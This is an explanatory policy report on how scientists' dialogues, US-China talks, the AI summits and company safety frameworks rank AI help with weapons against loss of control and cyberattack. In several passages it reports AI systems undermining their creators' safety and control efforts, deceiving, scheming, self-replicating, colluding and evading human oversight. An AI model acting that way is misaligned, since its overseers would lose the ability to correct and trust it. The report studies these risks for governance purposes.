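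This looks like support for the ease-of-imagining explanation. A general reader knows what a bioweapon is, while "autonomous replication" needs a paragraph of introduction that a news story may not have room for. But five articles are a very small sample, and two of them copied a third, so the pattern comes down to one editorial decision at an influential newspaper. Its reporters may instead have been thinking of what governments could act on, which would make the reordering evidence for the legibility explanation. In either case, weapons assistance was already on the scientists' list, and the press changed only its position.

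### Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists did not return to weapons assistance at their meetings for two years, so it was probably not the core of their agreement.

| Dialogue | Dangers stressed | Place of weapons | Main proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misinformation, weapons, loss of control, weakened institutions | Second | Immediate shutdown once a system crosses a red line |
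| Beijing, March 2024 | The five red lines | Third | Access to markets only under audited rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control, malicious use | None named | Proof of safety before release |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception, loss of control | None in the organisers' summary | Verifiable limits on behaviour |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattack, biological misuse | Second | Delayed release above a cyber threshold |

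The Venice meeting was about enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked developers to show national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. It added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability suggesting that a model is close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, but for models above it, a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) before any further training or release. These thresholds were the closest the dialogues had come to a working trigger, and they applied to any red line. In a newsletter about the meeting, the journalist Meaghan Tobin gave self-copying and deception as examples of warning signs.

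The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about deception, the danger that American officials had found hardest to classify. The signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". They called for verifiable global red lines on what an AI system does, supported by an international body. According to IDAIS's own website, they again presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials.

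In London in April 2026, the signatories raised biology again, but placed it behind cyberattacks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the statement, and its *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and expected the same pattern in biology "on a slower timeline". They asked states to recognise a common threat from people outside government, "from terrorist groups to lone individuals", and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility.

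Their remedies differed in the same way. For hacking, they wanted a legal compact with thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. For biology, they asked for stronger safeguards, better tests, early access for regulators and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They mentioned loss of control as a future risk and did not mention chemical weapons. A count of red-line lists would include London as another mention of weapons assistance, even though they proposed delaying a release only over hacking.

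The evidence behind the biological warning is selective in one place. The signatories wrote that by mid-2025 AI systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This fairly describes the individual tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but it omits the null result on the core sequence. The two language versions also give different stakes. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This may be a translation error, but it is still hard to believe that the signatories ranked the two dangers by a careful estimate of deaths.

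### Weapons assistance in Chinese texts

The Beijing statement alone cannot show that the concern about weapons is shared, because an American non-profit supported the meeting and Western scientists helped write the text. Documents that Chinese institutions wrote for their own use are a better test.

The most official Chinese document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee on cybersecurity published in September 2024 under the direction of China's internet regulator. It has no legal force, but it guides later standards. Its first version covers a wide range of risks, including bias, data leaks and social disruption. It also lists, as a risk of misuse, that AI will make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. President Biden's executive order had described almost the same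 danger eleven months earlier, with nearly the same verbs.

The resemblance suggests that the Chinese drafters had read the American text, but they dropped radiological weapons and added missiles, which matches the grouping that Chinese export-control officials already used. This is good evidence for the legibility explanation, because each government described the new danger using the weapons list it already administered. It is weaker evidence that China reached the concern independently.

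Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, discussed weapons assistance at greater length, warning that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of these weapons and that existing controls might then fail. It also made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Weapons assistance thus became more prominent in China's main technical guidance, but so did loss of control, which is supposed to be harder for officials to recognise.

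Chinese companies have been much less specific. In December 2024, seventeen of them signed a set of safety commitments covering safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety. Five more companies joined an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the new text did not define the frontier risks it was meant to address, and a company could keep the promise by studying fraud. At the same session in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui warned explicitly about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-affiliated institute that promotes the commitments. So the omission was not due to ignorance, although Concordia AI does not explain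 it.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released that month, is closer to the policies of Western developers. It sets red lines and, below them, early warning indicators in seven areas:

- cyberattack;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that runs without human control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
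- self-replication;
- collusion between systems.

The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these limits. One of the framework's seven areas covers weapons, and four or five concern systems acting against their operators' wishes. The framework omits nuclear and radiological weapons. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and reported on it, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so it is part of the movement it describes.

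These texts also provide a test of the claim that a network of American funders put weapons on the agenda. If it were true, Chinese authors outside the network should have given weapons less room. The standards committee gave them as much room as most American documents did, and later expanded the passage. A supporter of the claim could answer that the influence was indirect, because RAND helped draft Biden's order and the Chinese committee borrowed from it. This is possible for the 2024 wording, but it does not explain why Chinese officials kept and enlarged the passage after Washington had revoked the order.

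When Chinese leaders speak publicly about the dangers of AI, they more often mention losing control of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns on extreme AI risk, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and, in the same speech, for rules to prevent "abuses and malicious use". The compilation contains no Chinese statement about biological weapons. This is partly because MIRI was looking for concern about uncontrollable AI, but Concordia AI's reports show the same pattern. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly three months later that self-improving systems could exceed human control. In 2024 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an influential adviser on AI policy, named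 loss of control as an example of the "obvious common interests" on which countries could build global rules. He also wanted to prevent misuse by extremist organisations.

If weapons assistance became prominent because it was legible to governments, that effect differs between countries. Washington had offices responsible for weapons but none for loss of control, and the documents reflect this. Senior figures in Beijing talk quite comfortably about losing control of AI, perhaps because the idea is familiar to a ruling party that values control over technology. American experience is therefore a poor guide to which risk the two countries would find easier to discuss.

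### What the governments have said together

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's summit in November 2023. The declaration expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, so both governments had endorsed a text linking AI to biological danger before the Beijing scientists met. However, the declaration was broad and agreed by 28 countries, and China did not join the later ministers' statement in Seoul.

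That same month, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint text. The two countries took their first joint position on AI in November 2024, when the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that the leaders did not define how to put this into practice.

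The nuclear statement is a red line of a kind, but it has little to do with weapons assistance. It limits what two governments do with weapons they already own and does not address terrorists or chatbot users. It was also easy to agree on, because neither government wanted to hand its arsenal to a machine. By the same reasoning, a joint promise to stop AI helping terrorists with pathogens should have been at least as easy, but the leaders did not make one. Perhaps they had less need to, because the conventions already bind both countries. Or perhaps, as leaders of nuclear powers, they had the most practice discussing the danger of a nuclear accident.

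The two governments returned to the subject under President Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a formal dialogue. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned talks the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

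The two leaders met again in Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced both too, but called the technology AI rather than super intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The sentences announcing the dialogue don't mention weapons or non-state actors.

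On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what the dialogue would do when it continued in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent did not say whether the testing would cover help with biological weapons, though an American evaluator would probably assume that it does.

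The incident channel shows most clearly where official attention has gone. For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked specialists what the two governments might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely case was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Nobody in the article gave a biological example.

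Suppose a Chinese developer discovers that a user abroad has been asking its model how to grow a dangerous virus. Under Triolo's or Chan's example, the developer would have nothing to report, because no agent has escaped and no hospital has closed. The discovery might count as an incident under Sisson's second category, if officials included preparation for an attack as well as the attack itself. These were illustrations rather than draft rules, and Triolo said that the two governments would still have to agree on a threshold. But a threshold based on the accidents of 2026 would miss this kind of case, which is the one most red-line lists describe.

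### Common interest and suspicion

Several observers think the two countries are closer than their rivalry suggests. In October 2024, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, saw a "surprising convergence" in how Chinese and Western experts understand the risks of the most advanced AI. Concordia AI thought the Beijing statement could give governments a basis for agreeing on red lines. After the May 2026 summit, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

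On paper, the case for starting with weapons assistance is strong. A pandemic would cross borders, and neither the US nor China gains if a private group can start one. Both governments already belong to the conventions. The London signatories made agreement easier by covering only threats from people outside government, whom the Chinese version of their statement defines as actors without a government's authorisation. Neither country would have to open a state laboratory to inspection under such a promise.

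Suspicion could still defeat it. The US State Department has reported for years that it cannot tell whether China eliminated its historical biological weapons programme. China denies having such a programme, and its diplomats have demanded answers about the US Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. When Russia asked the Security Council in 2022 to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, China was the only other member to vote in favour. The origin of COVID-19 also remains a source of tension between the US and China.

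This history matters more for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Both countries could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA without learning anything about each other's military research. Comparing tests of AI models would be harder. To find out whether a model gives an expert meaningful help with a pathogen, evaluators need specialists, dangerous questions and a good idea of the correct answers. A rival could learn from that material or mistake it for offensive work. The London signatories seem to have noticed the problem, since they asked that research on biological defences be designed not to advance offensive capabilities. They also wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to evaluate models.

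There is also a broader distrust. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in talking, as a way to build confidence.

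But distrust over state programmes cannot fully explain why the talks left out biological weapons. Each government accuses the other of large-scale hacking, yet specialists still expected the new channel to cover cyber incidents first. The difference is probably that AI agents had broken into real organisations in the months before the September summit, while no one had used AI in a biological attack.

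## The two Seoul texts of May 2024

Ten weeks after the scientists met in Beijing, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit for governments and AI companies on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second. In the Commitments, which name no weapon, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough. The Ministerial Statement names chemical and biological weapons but does not say what anyone must do about a model that helps to make them.

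The two Seoul texts are easy to confuse. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, opened in July 2024, summarised both in one line as a commitment by 27 countries and 16 companies to set risk thresholds. Merging the texts further would wrongly suggest that the companies had agreed to halt over weapons assistance.

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
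|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| Who agreed | 16 companies at first | 27 countries and the EU |
| Weapons | None named | Chemical and biological, in the hands of non-state actors |
| Evasion of human oversight | Not named | Named |
| Cyberattack by or with AI | Not named | Not named |
| International law | Relevant agreements that the company's home government has joined | Both weapons conventions, Resolution 1540, human rights law |
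| Consequence | In the extreme, no development or deployment | None |
| Promised next | A safety framework from each company before the French summit | Proposals for shared thresholds before the French summit |

The leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed on a Seoul Declaration on the first day of the summit, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the leaders "note" the companies' promises but do not adopt them as their own.

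### The Bletchley Declaration

The ministers' paragraph on weapons grew out of a much vaguer passage. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, said they were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about AI amplifying disinformation. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes these risks to intentional misuse or to unintended problems of control. It doesn't mention weapons or weapons treaties. "Biotechnology" could mean a terrorist's pathogen, a laboratory accident or a badly designed commercial product, so each government could sign with its own idea of the danger.

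Governments also began to discuss thresholds at Bletchley. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. They could apply this rule to existing models or only to models that reached certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before deployment. The participants left this idea, along with several other ambitious ones, for the summits in South Korea and France. They had agreed that biotechnology was a worry, but nobody had yet proposed a threshold for it.

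### What the companies promised

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the Commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It then assesses whether a model has crossed or is close to a threshold, and explains how it will keep risks below that level, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting the model from theft. It also states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

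The Commitments give every company a trigger and let it choose what sets the trigger off. Suppose a company names two intolerable situations, a model that copies itself off the company's computers and a model that can shut down a power grid. Tests then show that one of its models can coach a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. The company can release that model without crossing any threshold it has set. Critics could reasonably say that it had failed to assess severe risks properly, but they could not cite a line in the Commitments about viruses.

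The company also judges its own safeguards, and the ban on development takes effect only after it has found them inadequate, which it has commercial reasons to avoid doing. The Commitments partly address this by requiring companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, and by stating that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. However, they allow companies to withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, and to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

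One clause bears indirectly on weapons. It says thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements" joined by the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. All sixteen original signatories had their headquarters in countries that belong to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions, so one can reasonably argue that each had to set a threshold for these weapons. But a company could answer that it was already aligned, because the conventions mainly restrict purposes and it had no hostile purpose.

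The clause's effect would also vary by country. Israel has joined neither convention, so a developer based there would have no such weapons convention to align with. Resolution 1540 binds Israel, but the Security Council imposed it, so it is doubtful whether it counts as an agreement to which Israel is "party".

Leaving the dangers unspecified probably made it easier to get so many companies to sign. The signatories included a phone maker, a cloud provider and several start-ups, and they disagreed about what was most urgent. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the press release for the first day, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere listed "the most pressing concerns" as misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. That would have been an odd way to endorse a text that put pathogens first.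 More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### What the ministers named

In paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's potential to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. The scientists in Beijing had ruled out substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction or with violating the two conventions. Because only states can violate the conventions, a strict reading left out a terrorist who gets help to grow and spread a known pathogen. The ministers' list of activities covers that case. But their text shares another weakness with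 the Beijing text, because "meaningfully", like "substantially", needs a baseline and the ministers gave none.

They then affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the two conventions, Resolution 1540 and human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". That qualification helps to explain how Israel could sign, because it meant that each government affirmed only the duties it already had.

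Paragraph 1.4 covers a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. This is close to what the Beijing scientists had written about self-replication and deception. A propensity is a tendency to do something unasked. The weapons paragraph does not use the word, presumably because the ministers were thinking of a model that helps when a person asks.

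The ministers also treated evidence differently in the two paragraphs. In 1.4 they noted the importance of gathering more data on highly autonomous systems, while acknowledging the need to prevent misuse or misalignment. They did not ask for more data in the weapons paragraph, although the controlled studies published by RAND and OpenAI four months earlier had found no statistically significant uplift. In a later paragraph they called for more data on "certain risks" but did not identify them. They apparently felt that the weapons danger needed less proof, as we would expect under the legibility explanation, since they already knew the subject.

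Yet paragraph 1.4 contains the more practical instruction. The ministers wanted to work with developers on safeguards for autonomous systems, such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight. For weapons, they listed legal texts and called for multilateral discussion of AI safety in general.

### Nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and state programmes

The ministers seem to have borrowed the vocabulary of Resolution 1540, but they dropped its reference to nuclear weapons. They may have done so because no model can supply fissile material. They may also have wanted to avoid an awkward reference to nuclear treaties, since India and Israel both signed the statement but have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only the ministers' general language on severe risks would cover a model that helped someone build a nuclear device.

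The absence of cyberattacks is more surprising, because governments at Bletchley had named cybersecurity before biotechnology. Six months later, the ministers did not mention attacks on computer systems, and the companies mentioned cybersecurity only as something they would invest in to protect their own models. The statement's examples are not exhaustive, so a government could still treat hacking as a severe risk, but it would have to make that argument without the statement's support.

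It isn't clear why hacking dropped out. Many of the signatories run their own hacking operations, and finding a weakness to exploit it takes much the same skills as finding it to fix it. Either fact could make officials reluctant to call the ability itself a danger. But neither reason is fully convincing, because the ministers could have limited the item to non-state actors, as they did with weapons. The omission looks worse in hindsight, because AI agents were breaking into real organisations two years later.

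Limiting the weapons paragraph to non-state actors spared ministers from having to consider any government's laboratories. The limit can also be defended on legal grounds, because the conventions already bind states directly and are weakest when applied to a private person who gets advice from a company's product.

The limit in the ministers' wording draws attention away from states with secret programmes, though. Such a state has trained staff and equipment, which the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lacked, so it might get more out of a capable model than an amateur would. The wording could also affect testing. An evaluator who reads "non-state actors" as meaning amateurs will measure whether beginners do better with the model than without it. That test would not detect whether the model saves an experienced team several months, which it might do even if it gives beginners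 almost no help.

### Whether the treaties shaped the list

The ministers' choice of weapons is good evidence for the treaty-precedent explanation. They named chemical and biological weapons, the two kinds that each have a convention banning them outright, and cited both conventions in the next sentence. The reference to "biotechnology" at Bletchley gave them no reason to add chemical weapons, and most of the public alarm since 2023 had been about pandemics. If they had copied the American CBRN category, they would have included radiological and nuclear weapons.

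The rest of the statement fits the explanation badly. In the paragraph after the one on weapons, the ministers named the danger of AI systems that evade their operators, and described it in more detail. The same governments agreed to both paragraphs on the same day. No treaty deals with such systems, so if the explanation were right, governments would have named this danger later, in vaguer language and with fewer signatories.

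Cyberattack adds little support for the treaty explanation either. The 2001 Budapest Convention requires its parties to outlaw hacking, and its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and most of the statement's European signatories. The ministers could have cited it but did not. India and others never joined, so the convention lacks the near-universal membership of the weapons treaties. That could explain the omission, but not why the ministers named evasion of oversight. The weapons conventions seem to have shaped how the ministers described the weapons danger, but they didn't need a convention to name a danger.

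### China's absence and Zhipu's signature

Chinese government representatives took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but China did not join the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the meetings but was not "part of the agreements". Its absence from the statement is weak evidence that it objected to the weapons paragraph, because the list of countries had changed in other ways since the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil and Ireland, like China, had joined that declaration but not the Seoul statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

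The paragraph's content makes an objection even less likely. China belongs to both conventions and voted for Resolution 1540, and four months after Seoul its standards committee listed nearly the same danger. The plans for joint work among AI safety institutes and for external evaluation of models may have been greater obstacles, since China had no comparable institute at the time. This explanation is a guess, but it fits China's record better than an objection to a sentence about terrorists and nerve agents.

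Zhipu, a developer based in Beijing, signed the companies' Commitments, which include a promise to halt but do not mention weapons. In March its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had personally signed the Beijing scientists' statement, which rules out weapons assistance. Zhipu also promised to seek its home government's input on thresholds "as appropriate". China's government did not back the ministers' text, which does cover weapons, so any shared threshold the ministers agreed on would not have had its consent.

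Signatures are limited evidence for testing the legibility explanation. The document covered topics ranging from evaluation to energy use, so China could have stayed out for several reasons. Its absence is weak evidence about whether its officials recognised the danger described in one paragraph.

### The British press releases

The British government's press release on the first day mentions no weapon. Its closest reference is to "misuse of technology by bad actors". The next day's release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, has three bullet points at the top. The first says that nations will work together on thresholds for severe risks, "including in building biological and chemical weapons". The release mentions evasion of human oversight only in the text below the bullet points.

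The second release also changed the wording in two small ways. It listed biological weapons before chemical ones, reversing the statement's order. Its main text used the phrase "malicious actors", which could include governments, whereas the ministers had deliberately written "non-state actors". The statement's exact wording appears further down, in the notes for editors, so a journalist who read only the main text would have thought the agreement was simpler and broader than it was.

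Two trade publications departed from the British emphasis. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* put evasion of oversight first and weapons second, and MLex's short summary gave evasion as its only example of a severe risk. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had moved bioweapons to the top of its story on the Beijing statement. Computer Weekly and MLex write for people who work in technology and regulation, who may not need a familiar weapon to take an AI story seriously. If so, the prominence given to an easily pictured danger depends partly on the audience, though three publications are too few to establish this.

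Computer Weekly reported in its headline that the nations would "set red lines". Beth Barnes, the head of the testing organisation METR, used the same term for the companies' promises, defining it as the point where development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Her definition is looser than a limit meant to hold under all circumstances. Both Seoul texts concern risks that are severe without safeguards or remain severe despite them, so a developer whose model could help with weapons would be free to release it with a good enough filter.

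### The search for shared thresholds

The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, which gave officials a date to work towards but did not commit the ministers to meeting it. The British government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

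The companies were to write their own thresholds in parallel. Tech Monitor noted at the time that they had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

Much of the public follow-up came from the OECD, which held its consultation over the summer of 2024 and surveyed experts that autumn. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 experts invited rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56) and governments could enforce (1.46), and they firmly rejected leaving the matter to companies alone (−1.43). They also agreed that countries should harmonise their thresholds (1.14), as the ministers had hoped.

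The surveyed experts gave less guidance on where to set a threshold. They agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), that experts have not agreed on how harm would occur (1.06), and that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate at each level (1.13). They gave only moderate support to basing capability thresholds on studies of human uplift (0.61), the kind of study most relevant to weapons assistance. The survey asked about types of thresholds rather than particular dangers, so it could not have produced a number for biological weapons. Schuett and colleagues published the results in August 2025, fifteen months after Seoul, and wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

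The definitions used by Schuett and colleagues also reveal an ambiguity in the Seoul texts. They used "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, and "capability threshold" for one that requires adequate safeguards. The experts agreed that a company should pause development if it crossed a red line (1.27), and agreed less strongly that it should pause if it crossed a capability threshold and could not find adequate safeguards (0.83). By these definitions, neither Seoul text contains a red line, and Schuett and colleagues took their examples of red lines from the Beijing scientists instead.

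On 7 February 2025, four days before the main Paris summit ended, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour side event on thresholds at an engineering school outside the city. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), refers to the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul. The speakers came from AI companies, research groups, the EU's AI Office, a nuclear safety agency and an aerospace department. None represented the body that administers the Chemical Weapons Convention or the small UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

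The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, describes an American aviation standard under which a catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they can study how parts fail. Some participants doubted that AI developers could do the same, since AI systems are new, serve many purposes and have little history of accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. Weapons assistance poses a further difficulty because the chance of an attack depends on whether someone wants to carry one out, which testing the model cannot reveal.

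The participants found that companies' published thresholds tended to cover the same dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. This list covered more kinds of weapons than the ministers had named, and it included cyberattacks, which they had left out. Some participants warned of groupthink and of applying one standard to dangers for which the evidence differs greatly. The account ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

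The Paris summit's statement did not include the shared thresholds. Its five themes were public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and had done more than any other government to promote thresholds, so its decision not to sign left the idea without an obvious sponsor.

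A year later the subject had disappeared from the official texts. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi that February, covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy. Its security section recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and says that a deeper understanding of security remains important. It sets no thresholds and does not mention weapons. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. The Carnegie Endowment described the summit series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi.

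The companies also made a different kind of promise in New Delhi. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two new commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had discussed national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that neither topic was included in the official outcome. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised global oversight in his speech.

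Among these four summits, only the Seoul ministers named a weapon, and they attracted fewer countries than any of the other three meetings. This is only weak evidence against the idea that weapons assistance is the easiest thing for governments to agree on, because the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had changed the agenda, and evasion of oversight disappeared from the official texts too.

Citing the conventions did not give the summit governments a shared threshold, because the conventions do not specify how much help is too much. The ministers might have made more progress by asking experts on the two treaties to define that limit with AI evaluators. The Paris session instead drew on examples from aviation and nuclear power, where most of the danger comes from accidents.

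The companies' promises had more practical effect, although they cited no particular treaty. They committed each signatory to publish thresholds by a set date, and several did. The summit was only partly responsible for this. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before, as its vice-president Anna Makanju pointed out in the first day's press release, and that framework already covered weapons.

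## Company safety frameworks and their capability thresholds

The Seoul Commitments let each company choose which dangers to set thresholds for, and almost every company with a published safety framework has set one for help with weapons. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic adopted the first framework that September, and eleven other developers had adopted their own by December 2025.

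### Counting the twelve frameworks

METR's comparison lists the dangers that each framework covers.

| Framework | Weapons | Cyber offence | Automated AI research | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN | Under investigation | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, misalignment |
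| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | None |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | No | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | No | Persuasion, discrimination |
| Meta | Biological, chemical | Yes | No | None |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | None |
| Naver | Biochemical | No | No | Loss of control |
| Cohere | No | Malware | No | Child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code |

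Eleven of the twelve frameworks name biological or chemical weapons, alone or as part of CBRN. Ten name cyber offence, or eleven if Cohere's item on malware counts. Six name automated AI research, meaning models that do the work of AI developers.

Weapons assistance therefore leads cyber offence by at most one framework, that of the South Korean internet company Naver, which gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. The lead is slightly wider among the nine frameworks that METR found to set capability thresholds. METR's excerpts show a weapons threshold in all nine and a cyber offence threshold in seven. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. For cyber offence, xAI relied on its models' refusals because outside testers had found the models less capable than professional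 hackers. Magic, which makes coding models, emphasised cyber offence more than weapons. It listed biological weapons last of four dangers and called them only "potentially" a concern.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed what their frameworks cover. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber item, which lowers the cyber count to nine, or ten with Cohere. It keeps thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but has none for nuclear or radiological ones, and it now also covers AI systems that might sabotage the work of people relying on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new laws, covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyber offence.

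Four frameworks in METR's table, those of Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI, named loss of control or something close to it. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI bring the total to six, just over half the number that cover weapons.

These counts overstate how many companies reached the same view independently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to Anthropic's. A company writing its first framework after the Seoul summit could start from several published examples, all of which covered weapons.

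### What the weapons thresholds require

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Tightens security and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
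| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keeps its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | Extends those protections to more uses and advises policymakers |
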